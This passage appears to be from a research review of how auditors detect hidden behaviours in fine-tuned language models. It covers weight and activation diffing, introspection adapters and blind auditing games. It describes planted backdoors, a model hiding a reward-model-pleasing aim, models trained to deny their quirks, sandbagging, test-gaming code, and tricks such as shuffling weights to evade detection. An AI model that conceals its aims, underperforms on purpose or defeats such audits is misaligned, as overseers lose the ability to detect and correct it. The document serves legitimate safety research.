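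Training changed how often the models used the features they already had. An ordinary crosscoder cannot measure this, because it gives each feature a single activation strength shared by all the models. Yu and colleagues use a crosscoder with separate inputs for the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. To measure one version of the student, they put its activations into both student inputs and leave the teacher's unchanged. They repeat this for the other version and compare how often each feature is active over 3 million tokens.

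The changes were small. For more than 98% of frequently used features, activation frequency changed by less than 20%. In the student that learned from the model trained by reinforcement learning, the features that changed most included many for words at which reasoning changes course. Compared with the original student, a feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often in the trained student and 34% less often in the teacher. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often in the trained student and 52% more often in the teacher.

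Small changes of this kind can affect performance. In the supervised fine-tuning experiment, the extra step made later distillation more effective. Yu and colleagues added the feature change caused by this step to the activations of a student that had skipped the step. Average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of students that had taken the step. Applying the same change to randomly shuffled features did not help.

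Hesitation is a poor clue to the kind of training, though. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a sparse model of how fine-tuning changed a network's computation, and applies it to a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Some of the features also controlled hesitation words, and removing those features shortened the responses, often with no loss of accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning also made features for "Wait" and "Alternatively" less active.

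### Comparing unrelated models

A base model is not always available for comparison, and a new release may have a different architecture from the models it is compared with. Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, but they need activations from both models for the same piece of text. The two models may split that text differently, as when one tokenizes "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then take the activations at the last token of each. This worked for 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

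They also divide the dictionary in advance. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 features could contribute only to the first model, 5% only to the second and 90% to both. Features reserved for one model therefore don't have to compete for places with features that help both. But the crosscoder will fill the reserved places even if the models differ in fewer ways, so a feature's presence there is not evidence that it is exclusive to that model.

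To see how often this misleads, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. They passed the second model's concepts through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture. The divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it generally also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

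For real models, they needed a test that did not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's to translate each feature. They then steered the first model with the original feature and the second with the translation, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. The features below all received the highest exclusivity score, meaning that the translated version did not have the same effect.

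In the comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, weakening the Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made the model discuss Tiananmen Square more truthfully instead of refusing, while strengthening it produced propaganda. Qwen also had narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy, and Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the feature was weakened, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted text but mostly made it up.

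These features are selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features in the exclusive parts do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they used Claude to pick out potentially concerning ones. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature. Results also varied across the five training runs: the broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. Finding no such feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that two models agree.

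"Exclusive" here also means only that Llama has no single direction in its activations that has the same function as Qwen's. Llama has presumably still learned what the Chinese government says about Taiwan.

### What such a feature proves about intent

The American feature is the weakest evidence of a developer's intent. In the published example, Llama normally gave a balanced answer and asserted American superiority only when the researchers strengthened the feature. Weakening the feature had no interpretable effect. A large amount of patriotic writing in the pretraining text could easily produce such a feature without anyone intending it.

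The copyright feature is stronger evidence because it controls refusals, which the model produces without steering and which developers commonly train into chat models. Still, OpenAI could have trained GPT-OSS-20B to refuse by rewarding refusals, by using written examples, or by using the answers of another model that already refused.

The Communist Party feature also affects ordinary answers, but it has more possible origins:

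- The pretraining text contained many articles from Chinese state media.
- Alibaba filtered out text that contradicted the official position.
- Supervised fine-tuning included approved answers to political questions.
- A reward function gave low scores to answers that criticised the government.

The first explanation requires no decision about politics, while the other three would probably involve one. Comparing Qwen with Llama cannot show which explanation is right, because the two models differ at every stage of training.

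A comparison with Qwen's own pretrained network would be more informative. The Gemma and Llama experiments suggest that this network may well contain a weaker version of the feature, so an auditor would need to measure how strongly the feature affects each model's answers. If chat training greatly strengthened it, approved answers or a reward would become more likely explanations. If it was already as strong after pretraining, the pretraining text would be the better explanation, though Alibaba could have chosen that text deliberately.

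The same comparison would help with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, in which the researchers found a similar feature. DeepSeek made this model by further training Alibaba's pretrained Qwen 8B network, which may already have contained the feature.

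## Reading training from differences in weights

The methods described so far run both models on some text, so they can miss behaviour that the text doesn't trigger. An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without running either model. The difference is a complete record of the net change, but for a model with 7 billion parameters it consists of 7 billion numbers, hardly any of which can be interpreted on its own. Researchers have therefore looked for a few directions that account for most of the change, or trained models to describe it in words.

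### The largest directions of change

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. A layer multiplies a list of activations a by a matrix W to produce a new list. If fine-tuning changes the matrix from W_base to W_ft, the output for the same input changes by

ΔW · a, where ΔW = W_ft − W_base.

Singular value decomposition rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple changes, from the largest to the smallest:

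ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is a pattern of input activations, u is the direction that the change adds to the output when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose fine-tuning on recipes changed a small matrix by (0.90, 1.20) in its first row and (−0.08, 0.06) in its second. The decomposition is:

| Input pattern v | Output direction u | Strength σ |
|---|---|---|
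| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All four numbers in the matrix changed, but the first direction accounts for nearly all of the effect. If later layers turn (1, 0) into words such as "simmer", the auditor has learned something about the recipes. But reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same matrix, so u alone does not show whether training made "simmer" more or less likely.

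Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used such directions to monitor models. They took the 20 largest from each of two matrices in every layer and recorded how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction during ordinary conversations. The monitor flags any input whose alignment with a direction falls outside the recorded range. They tested it on nine sets of models with backdoors, including one set poisoned during reinforcement learning. In eight sets, it flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger, and in the ninth, 67%. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

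This monitor works only if somebody uses the trigger. To audit models without suspecting anything in particular, Zhong and Raghunathan ran OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 described what the conversations at the two extremes had in common. Its descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of emoji directions correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user, but did not predict that OLMo would use emoji far more than Llama.

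OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also compare the directions with a sample of it:

| Subject | Share of the fine-tuning data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.8–7.7% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.7–3.7% | 0 |
| Poetry | 1.0–1.3% | 3 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |

The number of directions is a poor guide to how much of each kind of data was used in training. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model much, noting that OLMo solved only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems despite its training. If they are right, the method can miss much of what the data contained, because it finds what training changed. The descriptions also need to be checked against behaviour or data, as they were here, because even a random direction has some conversations at its extremes.

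### Translating the directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the directions directly into tokens, which requires no conversations. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so their best method first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates those layers' average effect. For the model that mentions whales after a trigger, this step moved a whale-related word from 28th place to 1st.

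The tests covered 12 models. Six of them covered five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways, and the other six were versions of these models that were also trained to hide their traces on ordinary text. A word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten for 11 of the models. For the other, which disparages Elon Musk, the best such word ranked 20th. The extra training that had kept Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens from detecting the whales did not affect this method's results.

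Two other tricks did defeat the method. Shuffling and rescaling a layer's hidden units, along with the weights connected to them, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but makes the weight difference look like noise. The highest-ranked whale-related word fell to 101st place after this change, and to 261st when the researchers trained only the matrices that read a layer's input. The method examines only the matrices that write a layer's output, which this training left unchanged. Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first in both cases, so an auditor would do well to compare both weights and outputs.

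The conditions were also favourable. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, and the researchers chose in advance which words to look for. In a large commercial fine-tune, the largest directions in the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate training.

### Tests against matched harmless models

A method that finds "whale" may have detected a hidden behaviour or just the subject of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, and found this problem in the weights as well as in Diff Mining's results. One LoRA model stops refusing harmful requests when it sees the word "BadMagic". Words about refusal ranked just as high for its control, which always refuses.

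The team also searched for the trigger by looking for the tokens that the changed matrices respond to most strongly. "Magic" ranked first for the backdoored model, but it also ranked high for the control, because both models had learned to respond to the word even though only the backdoored model's response was harmful.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built a method around this kind of comparison. They fine-tuned many copies of a model on one of three kinds of example: compliance with harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary tasks. The average weight change of the first group is the harmful reference, μ_C. The harmless reference, μ_N, gives equal weight to the averages of the other two groups. For an unknown model, their method, TRACE, finds the non-negative multipliers that fit best in

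ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

and calculates the score γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). Multipliers of 0.3 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.33. This is not an estimate of the share of harmful examples, but it rose almost perfectly in step with that share in all four models tested (rank correlations of about 0.99).

For the matched test, the researchers trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order with the same random seed. In each pair, one model learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse them. The table shows how often each method scored a harmful model above a harmless one. Guessing would be right half the time.

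| Method | Harmful model scored higher |
|---|---|
| TRACE | 99% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 74% |
| Statistics of the singular values | 68% |
| Differences in internal representations | 66% |
| Singular directions, adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan | 57% |
| Existing classifier trained on labelled adapters | 15% |

The comparison is unfair to some of the other methods. Zhong and Raghunathan designed theirs to flag suspicious inputs, not to score whole models. It also examines matrices that the fine-tuning in this experiment did not change, so Bao and colleagues had to apply it to different matrices. TRACE, by contrast, had reference models for both behaviours it needed to separate.

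TRACE lost that advantage in tests on models with a backdoor that produces toxic text. It gave the backdoored model the higher score only 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding backdoored models to the references raised this to 72%, ranging from 56% to 99% across the four base models. An auditor can use the method to look for known kinds of harmful training, but a low score does not rule out an unfamiliar kind.

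Bao and colleagues describe compliance and refusal as different training objectives. In the sense used here, all their models had the same objective, to predict the example answers. TRACE distinguishes what those answers taught the model to do. Bao and colleagues have not tested TRACE on reinforcement learning.

### Whether weights reveal the kind of training

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. This suggested that an auditor might recognise reinforcement learning just by counting the weights that had changed.

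Their further experiments undermine this as a test for reinforcement learning:

| Training | Responses used | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | The model's own | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | The model's own, after filtering | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Llama 3.1 8B) | Unlike the model's own | 7% |
| DPO (Llama 3.1 8B) | Similar to the model's own | 81% |
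| DPO (Zephyr 7B) | Unlike the model's own | 8% |

The share of unchanged weights depended mainly on how closely the training text resembled what the model would already write. Removing both the penalty for moving away from the reference model and another limit on the size of updates lowered the share only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

Many of the "unchanged" weights may also have received updates too small to change their stored values. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs an update of about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a single step is about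 26 times too small, so the stored value stays the same unless many steps add up. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses larger learning rates because they are less likely to destabilise it.

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to avoid changing the weights that matter most to a matrix's largest singular directions. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarises the theory as a combination of small steps, the pretrained model's structure and rounding. Studies also disagree about where the changes occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly across layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) places most of them in the middle layers. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning substantially changes the output layer as well.

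An auditor who finds that few weights changed can reasonably suspect a low learning rate or training on text much like the model's own. Reinforcement learning often involves both, but careful supervised fine-tuning can too. The auditor can learn even less about what was rewarded from which weights changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO with only a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was still more than twice that expected by chance, so the base model seems to influence which weights change.

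### Training a model to describe its own changes

An auditor can also learn the link between weights and behaviour from examples. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model in known ways. They then used a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning to train a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe what it learned in fine-tuning.

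In the first experiment, each of 4,760 copies had its own favourite topic, which it brought up only after a secret code. One copy, for instance, compared language models to basketball stars. The researchers used 4,660 copies for training and kept 100 for testing. If Mᵢ is one copy, q the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ the correct answer, training adjusts the adapter A to minimise

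−(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A).

The loss is low when every copy, with the adapter added, gives its own correct answer. Since every copy gets the same question and adapter, the information about the topic has to come from each copy's weights.

On the 100 test copies, the answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. When another model guessed the topic from each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. In a second experiment, each copy had learned 100 news stories based on one headline, and another adapter learned to recover the headline. An adapter from either experiment was essentially useless in the other, so Goel and colleagues had not yet found a general way to read weight changes.

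Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and much more varied behaviour. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories:

- 100 with quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context
- 100 whose quirk depends on a trigger
- 100 whose quirk appears only rarely
- 98 that follow a crude rule, such as always buying the cheapest home
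- 100 that play a harmful role, such as downplaying fire risks
- 100 that play a harmless role
- 56 with one harmful behaviour, often hidden among harmless quirks
- 28 that answer some questions correctly only when given a password

The first stage of training uses the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning. The second is meant to reduce invented answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter describe the models with those behaviours, and had a language model grade each description from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to make the adapter prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower. They also paired the true description of each model with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They trained the main adapter on only the first six of the eight listed categories.

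The researchers gave this adapter to an auditing agent working on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. At least one of the agent's ten guesses was right in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The lead is modest, but the AuditBench models had been trained to deny their behaviours, and the adapter had not been trained on models made in the same way.

The adapter was less successful at explaining why a model behaved as it did. On the model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, it reported 16 of the resulting behaviours across 100 questions, while the model without the adapter reported only two. But its answers never mentioned that the model was trying to score well with reward models, which was the purpose behind all 52. This may be because every description in the adapter's training covered what a model does, and none covered a broader aim connecting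 many behaviours. The 16 behaviours are useful clues to the learned goal, but an auditor would still have to interpret them.

A bigger practical problem is that the adapter tends to describe behaviours it learned to report even when the model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues tried a version of the adapter on two models trained to underperform on purpose. It mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from these models and 16% of answers from comparable models without this behaviour. Even the correct reports usually got the details wrong, for instance by naming a password like those in the adapter's training examples. Including the harmless roles in those examples reduced the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, apparently because it biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

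The adapter also sometimes reports behaviours that the base model already had. The researchers tested this with two behaviours, planting each in the base model before training the adapter so that every fine-tuned copy shared it. The adapter mentioned them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had added them later. An auditor could therefore mistake an inherited behaviour for an effect of the model's latest training.

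### Side effects that nobody planted

Real fine-tuning often has effects that its developers did not intend, and nobody has written descriptions of them for an introspection adapter to learn from. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured such effects. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, mostly for their own purposes. They tested each model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared its willingness to help with the base model's. They then trained an introspection adapter to report whether its model had become safer, riskier or neither, and by how much.

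The team also designed a new adapter that receives the contributions of the fine-tuning and the original weights separately. The table gives average scores out of 100, which combine accuracy with a measure that penalises neglecting the rarer answers.

| Test | Always the most common answer | Probe on activations | Ordinary adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
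| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The results in the last row are weak, and they matter most to an auditor with an unfamiliar model and an unexpected problem. For Gemma, the new adapter got the direction of the change right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that classification alone shows no clear practical advantage over a probe. However, both adapters described the changes much better than the fine-tuned models could unaided.

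### Different data, nearly the same weights

Even someone who could read weights perfectly might be unable to tell which data a developer used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi and others, 2021) makes this argument about developers who claim to have removed someone's data from a model. Each training step uses a small batch of examples and depends only on the batch's average gradient, meaning the average of the changes that each example would make to the weights. If two examples would change a weight by 1 and 3, the average is 2. A batch of two other examples that would each change it by 2 has the same effect.

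A dishonest developer could exploit this by forging a training record. The developer would replace each batch that contained a private document with one that doesn't contain it but produces the same or almost the same step. The record would then seem to show that the model was never trained on the document. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes exact forgery, in which the two steps are identical, from approximate forgery, in which they differ by a small error.

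Later work suggests that convincing forgeries are hard to produce. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that repeating the same honest training steps can give slightly different numbers. A forgery is convincing only if its error is about as small as these ordinary differences, a requirement earlier studies had largely ignored. The paper also cites a proof by Baluta and others that the existing attacks cannot produce exact forgeries, though this doesn't rule out better attacks. For simple, fully connected networks, finding an exact forged batch amounts to solving a system of linear equations. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives theoretical bounds on how large a region of possible data could serve as a forgery.

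These replies help someone who can inspect a full training record, with the data and the weights at every step. An auditor who has only the first and last sets of weights can infer much less, because two different training runs can end with nearly the same weights. Rounding the released weights to bfloat16 would hide many of the remaining differences. If a model's weights suggest that it learned from a particular cookbook, the auditor can conclude that its training had much the same effect as that cookbook would have had. To show that the developer used the book itself, the auditor would need more specific evidence, such as a misprint that the model repeats and that appears in no other source.

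## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Most of the researchers who tested the methods described so far already knew what they were looking for. A researcher may well overlook "kitten" in a list of a hundred tokens unless they already know that the model prefers cats.

A blind audit removes this advantage, as does the blind test proposed earlier for reconstructed rewards. One team plants a behaviour, and another looks for it without knowing what it is, when it appears or, in some versions, whether one exists. An outside auditor of a commercial model is in much the same position.

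### One aim behind 52 habits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a blind audit of a Claude Haiku model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, even when this makes its answers worse for users. The 70-billion-parameter model in which Kocher and colleagues found the word "chocolate" is a later replication of the Haiku model.

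Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training in three stages:

1. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate and numbers with a decimal place ("August has 31.0 days"), and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
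2. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases.
3. They trained it to hide its aim when questioned.

The second stage left out five of the biases, so the model knew about them only from the documents. If it exploited them too, it had probably learned something more general than a list of habits. Another of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit a model's behaviour might stem from flaws in its training, so hiding the aim was one way for the model to pursue it.

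To win, an auditor had to find the aim that connected the model's habits. An auditor who noticed only that the model added chocolate to onion soup might infer that it had been rewarded for adding chocolate. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found the connecting aim.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game with tools for chatting with the model, examining its internals and searching its training data. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

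The agents relied most on the interpretability tools and on searching the training data, which an outsider would not have. In the original audit, even the sparse autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents. The game is good evidence that a developer's own staff can trace a model's strange behaviours to a common aim, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could.

### The open copy

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. They replaced the second stage with DPO. The reward, which they could state exactly, was the number of applicable biases that a response exploited. For each prompt, they sampled six responses and paired the two highest-scoring with the two lowest-scoring.

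The resulting model exploited the five omitted biases more often than it had before DPO. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, the model exploited the omitted biases less often than before. They suspect that some of those responses did not contain these biases where they could have, which would have taught the model not to use them. DPO may have avoided this problem because it trains the model only on the difference between two responses.

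A further test suggests that the Llama copy may have learned a narrower tendency than the aim of pleasing reward models, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe it as having internalised. The researchers showed the models news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They then checked whether the models catered to this preference more when it belonged to a reward model than when it belonged to, say, an academic reviewer. During training, this gap grew by 11 percentage points in the original Haiku model but only slightly in the Llama model, where the increase could be due to chance.

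The copy's aim is also harder to uncover. In the original study, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of an assistant did so in 11.4%. Neither technique worked on the copy. It also almost never revealed its aim under automated questioning, even when the questioner had been given it.

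Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with an ordinary sparse autoencoder for Llama, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One feature was active both when the model added an irrelevant film recommendation or an unnecessary decimal place and when it processed the documents about biases. In the original Llama, this feature responds mostly to text about chemistry and technology, including some about machine learning. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so they could not say whether the feature would have helped in a blind audit.

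### Fifty-six models and a choice of tools

Auditing a single model provides little evidence about auditing in general. AuditBench has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests.

The researchers planted behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and these models then played the part of PRISM-4. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used conversations with the confessions removed. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the confessions as examples of what to avoid, and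 it hid the behaviours better.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It always had ordinary chat access and usually one additional tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
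| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. For the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

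How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

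Text completion, the best tool, averaged 58.0%, but its results differed even more between types of training. It found 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of document-trained models and 82.6% in the other, which implies an average of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will presumably write similar documents when asked to continue plain text, and those documents describe the behaviour. In these cases, the agent was largely recovering training data that contained the answer.

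Tools for reading or changing activations gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On the models trained with KTO, they did nearly 4 points worse than chat. The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues reached 59%. Their lead over the best text-based tool is now only one point, because AuditBench reports a higher score for that tool than Shenoy and colleagues did.

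### Why useful evidence can go to waste

While developing the tools, the AuditBench team gave a classifier the planted behaviour and used it to judge whether each tool's output pointed towards that behaviour. The agent wasn't told the behaviour and had to think of it. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three main reasons for it.

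Agents did not use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose how an answer began, they often picked words that the model would have written anyway.

Misleading evidence was another problem. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, which the agent then spent time investigating. Agents that read Petri's conversation summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. Half of the first group tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with ordinary chat almost never considered.

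Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The agent had a strong clue, a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

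The clues helped more when they suggested what to ask next. One model criticised proposed AI laws, and the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, but in 8 when features about AI governance guided its questions. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

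This gap probably also affects many of the methods in earlier sections, because the researchers who judged their output usually knew the planted behaviour, which was similarly available to the classifier.

### Auditing by comparing models

None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench, including ordinary chat, compared the target with its base model. One tool used sparse autoencoders made for the original Llama, but the agent saw only the features that were active in the fine-tuned model. Text-based tools did better than tools that read activations, but because no set-up compared the two models, this result is not evidence against model diffing, whether it uses text or activations.

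Leaving out the base model also makes the audits harder to score. AuditBench acknowledges that Llama had quirks of its own, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail because nobody had planted it. With access to the original Llama, the agent could have checked whether a quirk was already there.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, tests two methods that do make such a comparison. One uses the singular value decomposition of the difference in weights. For each matrix, it keeps only the largest direction of change, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds this back to the base model. The auditor then questions the simplified model. The hope is that the largest direction holds the model's planted behaviour and the smaller ones hold the effects of training it not to confess, so that the simplified model still has the behaviour but no longer hides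 it.

An earlier write-up, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, gives the reason for trying this. The researchers measured each matrix's stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

which is 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole change and 2 if two equally strong directions do. In the earlier recipe example, with strengths of 1.5 and 0.1, it is about 1.004. For most matrices in an AuditBench adapter that they examined, it was between 1 and 2.

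They asked each simplified model 15 general questions about its possible quirks and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for those trained on conversations. These figures are not directly comparable with AuditBench's, because AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator instead of GPT-5.

The two groups may differ because models trained only on demonstrations might be unable to describe their own behaviour, even if removing the smaller directions undid the concealment completely. Before any training against confession, these models confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models. The results fit the idea that the behaviour and the concealment lie in different directions, but the researchers have not tested this directly.

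The method also depends on there being only one behaviour to find. On the copy of the model with 52 supposed biases, keeping one direction per matrix revealed none of them, while keeping either two or three directions revealed three biases. With three directions, the investigator also began to suspect that reward models were involved. The experiment was brief, but it suggests that an ordinary commercial model, which learns many things in fine-tuning, would be a difficult case.

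The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the differences between the two models' logits while generating text, much like the amplification methods described earlier. According to the paper, it performs as well as the weight-based method. It can also use a reference model with a safety prompt instead of the base model, which would help an auditor who can see logits but has no earlier version of the model.

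In another blind test, described in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two nearly identical models, only one of which had a planted behaviour. They began with image classifiers, where the altered model had learned to label any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. A comparison using crosscoders picked the altered model in 9 of 15 pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. Measuring how easily small changes to the images confused each model worked much better, with 82% accuracy, but did not reveal that the triangle triggered the behaviour.

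The language models were harder to audit. In one pair of small Gemma models, one had learned to claim that incurable diseases have cures. The auditors immediately saw that it had a LoRA adapter and the other did not, but this only told them which model someone had fine-tuned. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, they noticed that it wrote more happy endings, but they still did not work out what it had learned. In another pair, comparing logits and decomposing the weights did not help them discover that one model promoted Tide detergent. These were small experiments by a single group of auditors, but they show that having an unaltered copy of a model does not make a blind audit easy.

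### When some of the models are harmless

An auditor who reports every oddity will find many planted behaviours, but will also accuse harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested for both missed behaviours and false accusations. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. One team made five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones did.

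After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and cleared one of the sandbaggers. According to a forum post about the audit, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the auditors wrote in their report that this sandbagger was the only model that should be deployed. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

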